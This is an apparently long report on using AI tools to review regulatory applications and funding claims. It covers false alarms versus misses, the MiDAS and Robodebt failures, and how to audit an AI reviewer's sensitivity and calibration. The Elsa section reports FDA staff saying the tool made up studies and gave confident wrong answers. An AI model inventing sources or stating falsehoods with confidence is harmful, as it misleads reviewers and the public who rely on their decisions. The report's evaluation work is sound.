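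LEXI's precision was 89%, partly because more than half of the dossiers were high-risk. Precision was 79% in South Africa, where 11 of the 30 dossiers were high-risk, and 95% in Botswana, where 21 of 30 were. Specificity was similar in the two countries.

Two experienced SAHPRA assessors judged each South African dossier without seeing LEXI's result, then settled their disagreements together. Danks and colleagues don't say whether Botswana's assessors did the same, and they did not measure how often assessors disagreed. In both countries the trial compared LEXI with expert opinion about risk, so it can't show whether LEXI would catch a medicine that later turns out to be faulty.

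An earlier version of LEXI classified only 80% of dossiers correctly, and the developer revised it before the final test. In Botswana, applicants named their files so inconsistently that one document title appeared in 11 nonstandard forms. The developer changed the software during the validation to handle these names. Because the Botswana results come from a tool already adjusted to those files, another agency should expect worse results at first.

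The trial's pass mark was 90% accuracy, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A tool that classed six of the 32 high-risk dossiers as low-risk and made no other mistake would have passed, with 54 of 60 right. Danks and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend thresholds based on sensitivity for future trials. LEXI also gives no probabilities, so an agency can't set its own threshold or check calibration.

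False alarms also matter, because they may delay cheap medicines. During SAHPRA's backlog project, a full review of a generic medicine's quality took a median of 272 days, compared with 68 days in the risk-based pilot. The time saving of about 91% that Danks and colleagues report for LEXI applies only to the scoring step, which took 1.5 hours instead of an estimated 16. LEXI is a proof of concept, so there is no record yet of what staff do when they rely on it.

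### Funding claims in Portugal

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that Portuguese reviewers used to process about 80,000 claims for home improvements such as new windows and solar panels. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted details from invoices and certificates, and the system compared them with what the applicant had entered on the form. It marked matching items "No Verification Needed" and flagged the rest for a manual check.

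In this study a "positive" is an item that passes, so the names of the two errors are the reverse of LEXI's.

| | "False positive" | "False negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Danks and colleagues | A low-risk dossier classed as high-risk (false alarm) | A high-risk dossier classed as low-risk (miss) |
| Marques and colleagues | A real error that the system did not detect (miss) | A flag where there was no error (false alarm) |

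The "negligible false-positive rate" in the paper's abstract therefore means that the system missed few errors. Marques and colleagues also write that they gave priority to minimising false negatives, which in their usage are false alarms. They were trying to spare reviewers needless checks, but a reader who assumed the usual meaning would think they had worked hardest to avoid missing errors.

A test of the system covered about 7,000 checks from 200 claims. About 88% of the outputs were accurate, and on average 76% of checks needed no human intervention. People kept control of every decision, so the 76% is not the share of claims that the system decided. It also includes outputs that were obviously wrong, such as those with a misplaced digit, so it should be at least as high as the 88%. It may be lower because it is an average across sections of the application.

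Marques and colleagues describe misses as rare, but a low miss rate can still produce many misses across a whole programme. At 35 checks per claim, 80,000 claims need about 2.8 million checks. One miss per 1,000 checks would mean about seven misses in the test and 2,800 in the programme. The test also took equal numbers of claims from each category of improvement, although heating and cooling made up almost half of the real claims and water efficiency about 0.5%.

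Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20% after the system was introduced. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, and requests for clarification fell slightly, from 2.13 to 2.05 per application. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. They may be right, but the study had no comparison group, and the reviewers were also gaining experience. Appeals are an especially poor measure of missed problems. Nobody appeals a payment they should not have received, so an agency that wrongly approved more claims would probably see its appeal rate fall.

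The same team built a system to summarise companies' applications for help with expanding abroad. For 50 applications that reviewers had summarised without AI, the similarity between the AI's summaries and theirs was 0.77, where 1 is the closest match. It rose to 0.99 for 11 applications where reviewers had the tool's help. Similarity would also rise if reviewers mostly kept the AI's draft, whether or not the draft was accurate. Automation bias can inflate any score that compares an AI reviewer with people who have already seen its output.

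A better test used 764 past applications in which reviewers had classified companies' planned activities without AI. The model agreed with the reviewers about 70% of the time, and it agreed with the applicants more often than that. If the reviewers were right, an AI reviewer with this tendency would accept too many of the applicants' descriptions.

Some reviewers who started using the claims tool after its launch lost confidence in it when they saw errors, typically minor ones or false alarms. False alarms also put off students in the joystick experiment, but the claims tool's benefits depended on people continuing to use it.

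### Bank prospectuses and capital rules

A bank supervisor who checks a new bond against the capital rules has to compare two long legal texts, the bond's prospectus and the rules. Most differences are harmless, because the prospectus adds detail or uses discretion that the rules allow. *Supervisory screening with large language models* (Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, 2026) describes a way to find the few that may matter. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published the paper.

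The researchers applied their method to Additional Tier 1 bonds, which are meant to absorb losses when a bank is in trouble. The bank can cancel the interest, and in a crisis the bonds can lose their entire value or turn into shares. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads the rules and the prospectus, and quotes pairs of passages that treat the same requirement differently.
2. It labels each difference as a narrowing, expansion, omission, ambiguity or contradiction.
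3. It repeats the comparison five times, without access to its earlier answers.
4. The analysts merge equivalent findings and rank them by how many of the five runs reported them.

GPT-5.5 Pro produced 576 findings for ten large European banks. Merging duplicates left 193. Of these, 45 appeared in all five runs and 34 in four, and Perez-Cruz and colleagues kept those 79 for expert review. About two-thirds concerned the events that make the bonds absorb losses.

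None of the 79 is necessarily a deficiency. The labels describe how two texts differ, and a legal expert still has to decide whether the rules allow the difference and whether it matters. The prompt in *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*, by Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, tells the model not to leave out findings because they seem minor, so the search is deliberately broad.

The ranking measures how consistently the model notices a problem, and a subtle problem can be more serious than an obvious one. Like the unanimity rule for the school evaluators, the cut-off is most likely to remove subtle findings. A finding that each run has a 60% chance of reporting has only a 34% chance of appearing in at least four of the five runs. The cut-off removed 114 of the 193 findings, including 56 that appeared only once. An agency that adopts this method should have experts read some of the removed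 findings as well.

### Two clauses that mattered years later

Perez-Cruz and colleagues tested the procedure on two banks whose bond terms had already led to legal disputes. Swiss rules required Credit Suisse's bonds to absorb losses before the bank received public support. The prospectus for bonds issued in 2014 counted only support that improved, or was about to improve, the bank's capital adequacy. The model found this narrower wording in all five runs. In March 2023 Credit Suisse received emergency liquidity assistance, and the Swiss regulator ordered the bank to write off bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Bondholders are still disputing whether that assistance met the condition in the contract.

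The second case was India's Yes Bank. Its 2013 bonds required shareholders to take losses before bondholders, as the rules then did. India's central bank dropped that requirement in 2015. When the bank failed in 2020, its 2016 and 2017 bonds lost their entire value, but the 2013 bond survived. The model compared the 2013 prospectus with the rules in force in 2020 and reported a contradiction in all five runs. It did not report that contradiction for the two later bonds.

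Whether the Yes Bank flag is correct depends on the decision. It would have been a false alarm for an official approving the bond in 2013, because the terms complied with the rules of the time, but it was a useful warning for a supervisor planning a rescue in 2020. An AI reviewer therefore needs both the date of the applicable rules and the decision it is helping with.

The model's findings might have come from its training data, since these disputes are well known. To address this, Perez-Cruz and colleagues removed names and dates from the documents. They then ran a stronger check, editing the prospectus to agree with the rule and, separately, the rule to agree with the prospectus. Either edit made the finding disappear for both banks, so the model was responding to the text.

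The check is too small to provide an error rate, because finding both of two known problems is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from about 16% to 100%. Perez-Cruz and colleagues also don't say how many other differences the model found in the same two prospectuses. They want tests before routine use on documents that experts have assessed independently, to measure how many highly ranked findings matter and how many important differences are left off the list.

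### Elsa at the FDA

FDA launched Elsa, its general-purpose AI tool, on June 2, 2025. FDA said in its announcement that staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical protocols and scientific evaluations. Elsa carried a disclaimer that staff should verify its answers. One staff member told RAPS (2025) that they had probably seen fewer errors than others because they had Elsa work from documents they uploaded.

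According to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told reporters later that month that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when it has to cite documents from a library, but could do so otherwise, like any other language model. Requiring citations makes invented sources easier to prevent, but it doesn't stop a model from misreading a real document or reveal a relevant document that the model failed to cite.

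In July, CNN reported on interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Three of them said that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, made up studies, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, and employees also said it misrepresented real research. When staff tested it with simple questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children, it gave confident wrong answers. Others found it helpful for meeting notes and summaries. Futurism reported from the same interviews that another employee complained of wasting time on the extra vigilance the tool required.

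Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reports that Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, told CNN he had not heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. The agency also admitted that Elsa could hallucinate like other models, a statement Gizmodo attributes to Makary and The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* attributes to Walsh. A spokesperson gave a more hostile official response, saying that CNN had mischaracterised the agency's information and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. The spokesperson did not answer when Gizmodo asked what was inaccurate.

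These interviews show that some staff found serious errors, but not how common the errors were, because nobody counted the correct answers. They also don't show that an invented study affected any decision on an application.

### Feedback that made no sense

Complaints from applicants came later and are harder to trace to Elsa. At a conference in December 2025, Nathan Brown, a lawyer who represents life-science companies, described cases in which FDA's decision might not be wrong but the feedback did "not make sense". *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports his suggestion that the reviewer may not have read or written the feedback. Brown offered no proof that AI had written it, and human reviewers have sent confusing letters before.

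Animal studies often include background findings, which are minor abnormalities that would have occurred without the drug. Steven Bulera, an executive at Charles River Laboratories, which runs such studies for drug companies, asked whether Elsa might flag findings that a human would accept as unrelated to the drug. He said drug companies had started to send questions about them, according to Drug Discovery News' *Drug developers rethink submission strategies amidst FDA's new AI tool*. If Elsa was the cause, these are the true but immaterial flags described earlier. A model can easily raise them because the abnormality is in the data, and an applicant may have to search old studies to answer them.

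Since those first reports, FDA has moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* (Wagner), a law firm's note, dates a change of model to March 2026. Version 4.0 followed on May 6, together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. Elsa can now search the agency's records directly, so staff no longer have to supply each document.

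Access to more records should prevent some false alarms, such as the one in the puncture-rate example, but Athni warns that one retrieval error could now spread through several stages of a review. Since the model has changed, the complaints from July 2025 are weak evidence of how well version 4.0 works. An agency needs to repeat its tests after such a change, because a new model may have a different balance of false alarms and misses even if it is better overall.

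FDA's plans may change again. Bilodeau reported in July 2026 that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain (*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

### Time savings without error rates

According to Wagner, FDA has said that Elsa can do in six minutes some tasks that used to take reviewers two to three days. The comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how long people spend checking the result. If a six-minute summary takes a day to check, the saving is still large, but it drops from nearly the full two to three days to one or two.

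The agency's only public accuracy figure is for redacting confidential information, not for flagging deficiencies. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) recounts that officials told a conference in May 2026 that AI-assisted redaction was 98% accurate. Even for redaction, this figure doesn't separate missed passages from needless redactions. If only 2% of passages in a set of documents were confidential, a tool that redacted nothing would also be 98% accurate.

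Officials also described REN Bench, an automated test that compares language models' answers with FDA's own data, but Turow gives no results from it. One official warned that AI tools do not weigh the quality of scientific evidence and that their answers can vary between queries. Turow also says that staff use AI in connection with warning letters about promotional materials, although officials had said publicly that the agency did not use it for enforcement. The agency bears the burden of proof in that work, so an unsupported flag should carry less weight than it would in a device review.

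Dave and colleagues give the most detailed estimate of savings in nuclear licensing, projecting that a proposed system would cut the time from 42 months to 15. This projection does not show what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has saved with its own tools.

Neither FDA nor the NRC appears to have published how often its AI tools raise false alarms or miss deficiencies in applications. BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* found it unclear whether FDA had an effective way to measure Elsa's accuracy, and the health department did not answer BioSpace's questions. Both agencies may have internal figures. Publishing separate figures for the two errors, even from a small sample, would be more useful than another estimate of hours saved.

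### Michigan's unemployment system

Two older systems, neither of which used a language model, show how much harm false alarms can do when nobody checks them. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which looked for discrepancies between what claimants had reported and information from employers. In some cases it spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for only part of that time could appear to have hidden income.

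MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire about the discrepancy, often to an online account that the person had stopped using. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system could find the person guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. It collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

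A discrepancy is a reason to ask a question, but MiDAS treated it as evidence of intent to deceive and treated the claimant's silence as confirmation. In the terms of patent examination, the claimant had to rebut a *prima facie* case that the agency had never made.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. The table gives the results it announced in August 2017, with rounded totals.

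| | Fraud findings | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,200 | 85% | 15% |
| With some human involvement | 22,600 | 44% | 56% |

About 44,000 of the findings were wrong. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of case, and the 44% error rate with human involvement is still far too high for accusations of fraud. Even if every automated finding had been equally strong, a precision of 15% would be acceptable only if leaving a fraud unpunished were more than five times as bad as punishing an innocent person. Blackstone held the opposite view, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

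Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, when some claimants had already waited almost nine years.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 it compared the income people reported to it every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person did not explain the difference, the department divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every two weeks. Critics called the scheme Robodebt.

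Suppose someone had no income for 13 fortnights and correctly reported this, then found a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Their tax record shows A$26,000. Averaged over the year, this is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden income during the months without work. The arithmetic is right, but by law, benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

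Before the scheme, the department investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. At its height, the automated system started about that many investigations in a week. The department had effectively moved the burden of proof onto the people it accused, who had to find payslips from years earlier, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. Debt collectors pursued some of those who couldn't find them.

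In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. When the same court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. It agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

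Robodebt has no error rate comparable with Michigan's. All the debts that depended on averaging lacked a legal basis, but some of the people probably owed something, and the government issued refunds without recalculating each case. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had received legal advice as early as 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

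### Claimants and companies

A company that applies for a licence usually knows its file better than the agency does. It has staff who can find the report in Appendix C, and often lawyers who know how to object. According to Wagner, companies may be able to raise FDA's use of AI in an appeal, a request for supervisory review or a formal dispute. A 2026 advice column in Clinical Leader recommends that they keep timestamps, cite the data that answer an AI's concern, and explain why a flagged issue isn't relevant. Few people who have just lost a job could prepare such a reply in ten days.

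The consequences of a false flag also differ. On a device application, it delays a permission the company does not yet have. Agencies used MiDAS and Robodebt to take back money that people had already spent on rent and food, and false flags from MiDAS also carried an accusation of dishonesty. A correction two years later doesn't undo the harm to someone with no savings.

The burden of proof also differs, because an agency that accuses a person of fraud has to provide the evidence. A missing reply is very weak evidence, since the person may never have received the letter. An AI reviewer should not treat silence in enforcement cases the way it does in licensing.

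The contrast between companies and claimants can be overstated. A two-person firm with one product may run out of money while it answers a mistaken request. Patients waiting for that product also suffer from the delay, and they can't appeal because they have never seen the request.

### Why the record is lopsided

An applicant who receives a false alarm knows the facts and has a reason to object immediately. When the reviewer misses a deficiency, the applicant is often pleased to get an approval, and the people who may be harmed usually don't know the deficiency existed. The wording in Credit Suisse's bonds caused no trouble for almost nine years, and it might have caused none if the bank had stayed healthy.

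Staff likewise notice studies that Elsa made up more easily than facts it left out. Looking up a cited study will reveal that it doesn't exist, but a reviewer will discover that a summary omits a dangerous side effect only by reading the original.

Invented numbers show how far this can distort an agency's view. Setting A in the earlier example produced 95 false alarms and 5 misses. Suppose the human reviewer lets through one false alarm in ten and finds none of the misses. Suppose also that half of the applicants affected by those false alarms complain within a year, and that one miss in five causes visible harm, but only after several years. At the end of the first year, the agency has about five complaints about false alarms and knows of no misses. But if each false alarm that gets through does 20 units of harm and each uncaught miss does 100 on average, as in the earlier example, the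 false alarms did about 190 units of harm and the misses will do 500 on average.

An agency that adjusted its threshold in response to complaints would raise it, and complaints would fall. The extra misses would not appear in the record until much later, possibly after the officials responsible had left. When one becomes a scandal, the agency may lower the threshold too far, because a single disaster is little evidence of how many deficiencies it usually misses.

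Complaints don't measure false alarms reliably either. Some companies answer a needless question because that is quicker than arguing, or because they'll need the same reviewer's goodwill next year. In Michigan and Australia, many people complained to the agencies early on, but they had too little power to make anyone count the false alarms, and the systems ran for years.

The available records are better evidence that an error happened than of how often such errors happen. A low number of known misses is especially weak evidence of safety unless someone has looked for misses, for example by having experts read a random sample of the files that the AI reviewer did not flag.

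## How to check an AI reviewer's calibration once it is in use

An agency that only counts how many flags were right can't tell how many deficiencies the AI reviewer missed.

Suppose an AI reviewer examines 1,000 items, of which 50 are deficient. It flags 40 of these and raises 30 false alarms, as in setting B of the earlier comparison. If staff check only the 70 flagged items, they find 40 deficiencies, all of them flagged, so the AI reviewer's sensitivity appears to be 100%. Its true sensitivity is 80%, because the other 10 deficiencies are among the 930 items nobody checked.

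Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if cancer was equally common among people with the same scan result who had no biopsy, there were about 117 cancers and the scan caught 67, or 57%. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

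Checking only the items an AI reviewer flagged can't put an upper limit on how many deficiencies it missed, whatever statistical method is used. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) by imagining two sets of files with identical flagged items. In one set every unflagged item is sound, and in the other every unflagged item is deficient. Someone who reads only the flagged items can't tell the two sets apart, because the evidence is the same.

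### Reading a random sample of unflagged items

The agency therefore has to read some unflagged items. If experts read a random 300 of the 930, they should find about 3 of the 10 misses. Each sampled item represents 930/300, or 3.1, unflagged items, so 3 misses in the sample give an estimate of about 9.3 in total. The estimated sensitivity is then about 40/49.3, or 81%.

That estimate is very uncertain. With 3 misses in the sample, the 95% interval for total misses runs from 3 to 23, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. One more or one fewer miss can change the result a lot. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical cancer study that reported 100% sensitivity because none of the women who tested negative and had the full examination was ill. One such case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

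Finding no misses doesn't prove there are none. If 1% of unflagged items were deficient, a random sample of 300 would still contain no deficiencies about 5% of the time. This is the basis of the "rule of three", by which an event that has not occurred in *n* cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

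1% of the 930 unflagged items is about 9 misses, almost as many as there really are. (An exact calculation gives 7, because the sample covers nearly a third of the unflagged items.) To bring the limit down to 0.5%, the experts would have to read 598 items and find no misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no valid method can avoid this extra reading, which roughly doubles when an agency halves the number of misses it wants to rule out.

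An agency can learn more from the same effort by reading more of the items that the AI reviewer nearly flagged, as long as it also samples the rest and weights the results. In the 2026 paper *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, reviewers reread 90 of a cybersecurity benchmark's 1,400 labels, taking extra ones from the suspicious categories. They found 2 wrong labels, or 2.2% of the sample. Weighting lowered the estimated error rate to 0.85%, because both errors came from a category with only 149 of the 1,400 tasks.

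Experts' mistakes matter more when deficiencies are rare. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), two experts checked a test's reference answers for defects and agreed on 94% of 153 items. If experts wrongly called 1% of sound unflagged items deficient, a sample of 300 would contain about 3 false misses, as many as the real ones. A second expert should therefore check each apparent miss.

The agency should also fix the sample size in advance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) explains that the usual confidence intervals are not valid if staff stop reading as soon as the result looks good. The paper offers a method whose intervals remain valid whenever staff stop.

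### Flagged or unflagged items?

A small audit can show what a larger one should cover. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, in order to measure how much more remote jobs pay. About 95% of the postings the model labeled remote were remote according to their text. Someone who checked only those postings would have approved the labels, but the model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote.

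The misses were also not random. The model caught short postings that mentioned remote work near the top and tended to miss long ones that mentioned it once, which were often for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. Correcting the misses removed the error, while correcting the false positives did not. (About half of the missed postings said nothing about where the work took place, so the model could not have labeled them correctly from the text.)

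An AI reviewer could have a similar weakness. It may catch a missing form in a short application but overlook a contradiction in a 2,000-page one, and the longest applications may well be for the most complicated products.

Farahat recommends a pilot audit of 150 to 300 records from both groups. The auditor estimates the number of misses per false positive and checks whether the missed cases differ from the caught ones in a way that affects the result. The auditor then directs the rest of the audit to where errors do the most damage. The table shows the recommendations from this procedure for the job postings and for simulated data.

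| Labels | Records read | Misses per false positive | Share of the damage from misses | What to read next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 350 | 22 | 91% | Unflagged |
| Improved with a rule about job location | 350 | 2.7 | 51% | Both |
| Simulated, with random errors | 400 | 0.4 | 45% | Both |
| The same simulation, larger pilot | 1,500 | 0.4 | 21% | Flagged |

In the simulation, misses caused 12% of the damage, but the smaller pilot found only four misses, too few to determine their share.

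Farahat measures damage to a pay estimate, whereas a regulator would use its own costs. At the earlier costs of 100 for a miss and 20 for a false letter, setting B's 10 misses cost 1,000 and its 30 false alarms cost 600, so most of the further reading should go to unflagged items. Setting A's 5 misses cost 500 and its 95 false alarms cost 1,900, so flagged items should come first. An agency can't make this comparison until it has read some unflagged items. If the pilot finds no misses, the agency should plan the next round on the assumption that the miss rate could be as high as 3/*n*, not zero.

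### Planted faults, double review and later outcomes

Planting faults takes less reading than searching for natural ones. An expert outside the review team copies part of a live application and introduces a fault, such as a test report for the wrong model of device. The AI reviewer and a human reviewer then review the altered copy as usual. The expert keeps a list of the faults and removes each one before it can affect a letter or decision. The agency counts how many faults the AI reviewer flagged and how many of those flags the human reviewer accepted.

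If the AI reviewer flags 40 of 50 planted faults, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 66% to 90%, about as narrow as the one from reading 300 unflagged items. But this estimate covers only the kinds of fault that the expert thought of. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) makes the similar point that artificial test cases directly measure performance only on the kinds of cases their generator produces. Planting faults also uses staff time, and a planted fault that goes undetected could delay a real applicant. Senior staff should approve the programme, and reviewers should know that it exists, but not which files it affects.

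In an independent double review, a person reads a whole application without seeing the AI reviewer's flags, and a second expert compares the two sets of findings. The AI reviewer's estimated sensitivity is the share of the real deficiencies found by the person that it also flagged. This estimate is too high if people and AI tend to overlook the same problems. Suppose there are 50 real deficiencies, 30 obvious and 20 subtle, and the AI reviewer flags all the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones. Its true sensitivity is 80%. If the person finds 27 obvious deficiencies and 4 subtle ones, and the AI reviewer flagged 2 of those 4, its estimated sensitivity is 29 out of 31, or 94%.

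Audit readers should not know what the AI reviewer concluded or whether the agency approved the product. In Farahat's audit, a reader who could see salaries seemed more inclined to classify well-paid jobs as remote, though the evidence was inconclusive. Under Farahat's protocol, two readers quote the passage that decides each case and settle their disagreements by a written rule. If the file doesn't answer the question, they mark the case "undetermined", and the final report gives results for both possible answers.

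An agency can also compare flags with later events, such as accidents, recalls and adverse event reports. Only this method can reveal a deficiency that every expert overlooked. It is slow, and flagged items often get a stricter test than unflagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same problem in a study of lung scans, where 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive test for a blood clot, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on whether a clot became apparent later. Following up negative results with a weaker test tends to make a scan look more accurate than it is.

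Outcomes can also make a correct flag look wrong. If the AI reviewer flags a weak battery and the manufacturer replaces it, nobody is burned, and the record shows a flag followed by no harm. An accident may also result from misuse rather than a deficiency in the application. An agency should therefore reopen the file after a serious outcome to see what the AI reviewer could have found, but should not automatically count the outcome as a miss.

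### Drawing and reading a calibration plot

The same checked items can show whether the AI reviewer's probabilities are accurate. To draw a calibration plot, an analyst:

1. collects items for which experts have established the answer, including unflagged ones;
2. sorts them by the AI reviewer's stated probability and divides them into groups, often ten;
3. works out the average stated probability and the actual share of deficiencies in each group, giving each sampled item the right weight;
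4. plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the actual share on the vertical axis.

If the AI reviewer is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the stated probability was too high. For a regulator, narrow groups around the thresholds for a private note and a letter are better than ten groups of equal size, because most items have a very low probability and a small error near a threshold can change the decision.

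A poorly calibrated model can flag too many cases even if it ranks them well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict heart disease and rank patients by risk almost equally well. With the same 20% threshold, one would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the other 206, because the second overestimated the risk.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggestion that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without it. If 5% of items are deficient, a random sample would need about 4,000 items to include 200 deficiencies. An agency with fewer cases can use simpler checks. It can add up the stated probabilities and compare the total with the number of deficiencies, or fit a line to see whether the probabilities are generally too extreme.

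### When a good average hides a problem

Every point on the plot is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The table uses invented numbers for items that an AI reviewer gave the same probability.

| Items | Stated probability | Number | Real deficiencies | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large applicants | 70% | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Small applicants | 70% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
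| Both | 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Routine paperwork | 2% | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Sterility tests | 2% | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| Both | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Both averages lie on the diagonal, yet 60% of the flags sent to small applicants are false alarms, compared with 20% for large ones. The sterility tests should get a private note, for which the threshold is 6%, but the AI reviewer doesn't flag them because it puts the probability of a deficiency at only 2%.

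Real models have this problem too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested twelve language models on four sets of questions and found that many were overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others, to varying degrees. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) found that one model's overconfidence ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points depending on people's ethnicity and education.

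An agency should therefore draw separate plots for major and minor deficiencies, for types of product, and for small, large and first-time applicants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also offer a method for finding groups that nobody thought to check. It learns which inputs have similar errors and averages the gap between confidence and outcome across those inputs. An agency should confirm any group it finds on new data, because a search through many groups will turn up some differences by chance.

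Small groups are difficult to check. If experts read 30 unflagged items from small applicants and find no misses, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. The agency can combine several years of data, sample more heavily from that group, or plant rare, serious faults. If it finds a difference between groups, it should look for the cause before adjusting the probabilities. For example, small firms may name their files in ways the software doesn't recognise, in which case better software would help them more than a lower confidence figure.

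### Net benefit

Calibration doesn't show which of two settings an agency should use. Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure for this called net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For a flagging threshold *t*, it is:

net benefit = true flags per item − false flags per item × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The last factor is how many true flags one false flag cancels out, which is 0.2 at a threshold of 1/6. The table compares the two settings at the thresholds given earlier for a private note and a letter.

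| | Note, *t* = 3/52 | Letter, *t* = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A (45 true, 95 false) | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Setting B (40 true, 30 false) | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Flag all 1,000 items | −0.008 | −0.140 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 |

Setting B's score of 0.034 for letters is equivalent to 34 correct flags per 1,000 items with no false alarms. For notes, setting A scores higher by the equivalent of only one correct flag per 1,000 items. If one of the five extra deficiencies that A found turned out not to be real, B would be slightly ahead. The two settings score equally at a threshold of about 7%. Officials who disagree about exactly how to weigh false alarms against missed problems can still agree on a setting if their thresholds are all above or all below that figure.

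*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) advises choosing the option with the highest net benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant, but also considering the time and trouble that option takes. Setting A needs twice as many checks as B. The note threshold already accounts for the effort of checking, but a team that is short of staff might reasonably choose B anyway.

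Net benefit uses only true and false flags, so an agency can compare settings A and B without reading any unflagged items. It is also easy to misuse, because both settings could have a positive net benefit and still miss the same fatal defect. Net benefit also counts every correct flag equally unless the agency calculates it separately for major and minor deficiencies.

### Why an accepted flag may still be wrong

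All these checks need a reliable way to decide whether a flag was right. Human reviewers' decisions are as misleading here as they are for training. If reviewers behaved like the French radiologists in the breast-screening study, they would accept about 38 of setting B's 40 correct flags and 15 of its 30 false alarms. Setting B's precision would then appear to be 76%, when the true figure is 57%. With reviewers like the English pairs, it would appear to be 54%, which is close to the true figure only because the false alarms they accept nearly offset the correct flags they dismiss.

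Counting a flag as correct because a reviewer accepted it can also make a calibration plot circular. If reviewers accept about 90% of the flags marked 90% because they trust that figure, the flags will look well calibrated whatever the files contain. An applicant's compliance with a request doesn't prove that the flag was correct either. The agency should have experts who can't see the AI reviewer's output re-examine a random sample of both accepted and dismissed flags. The experts also need to record deficiencies missing from the agency's original list of answers, as in the earlier tests with incomplete answer keys.

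### When to check again

An agency should repeat the checks whenever a change could affect the AI reviewer's errors, such as a new model, new instructions, a new rule or guidance document, or a new kind of product or applicant. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* warns that miscalibration becomes more likely as new cases differ more from those used to develop a model. The vendor's contract should require notice of every model update, including those the vendor considers minor.

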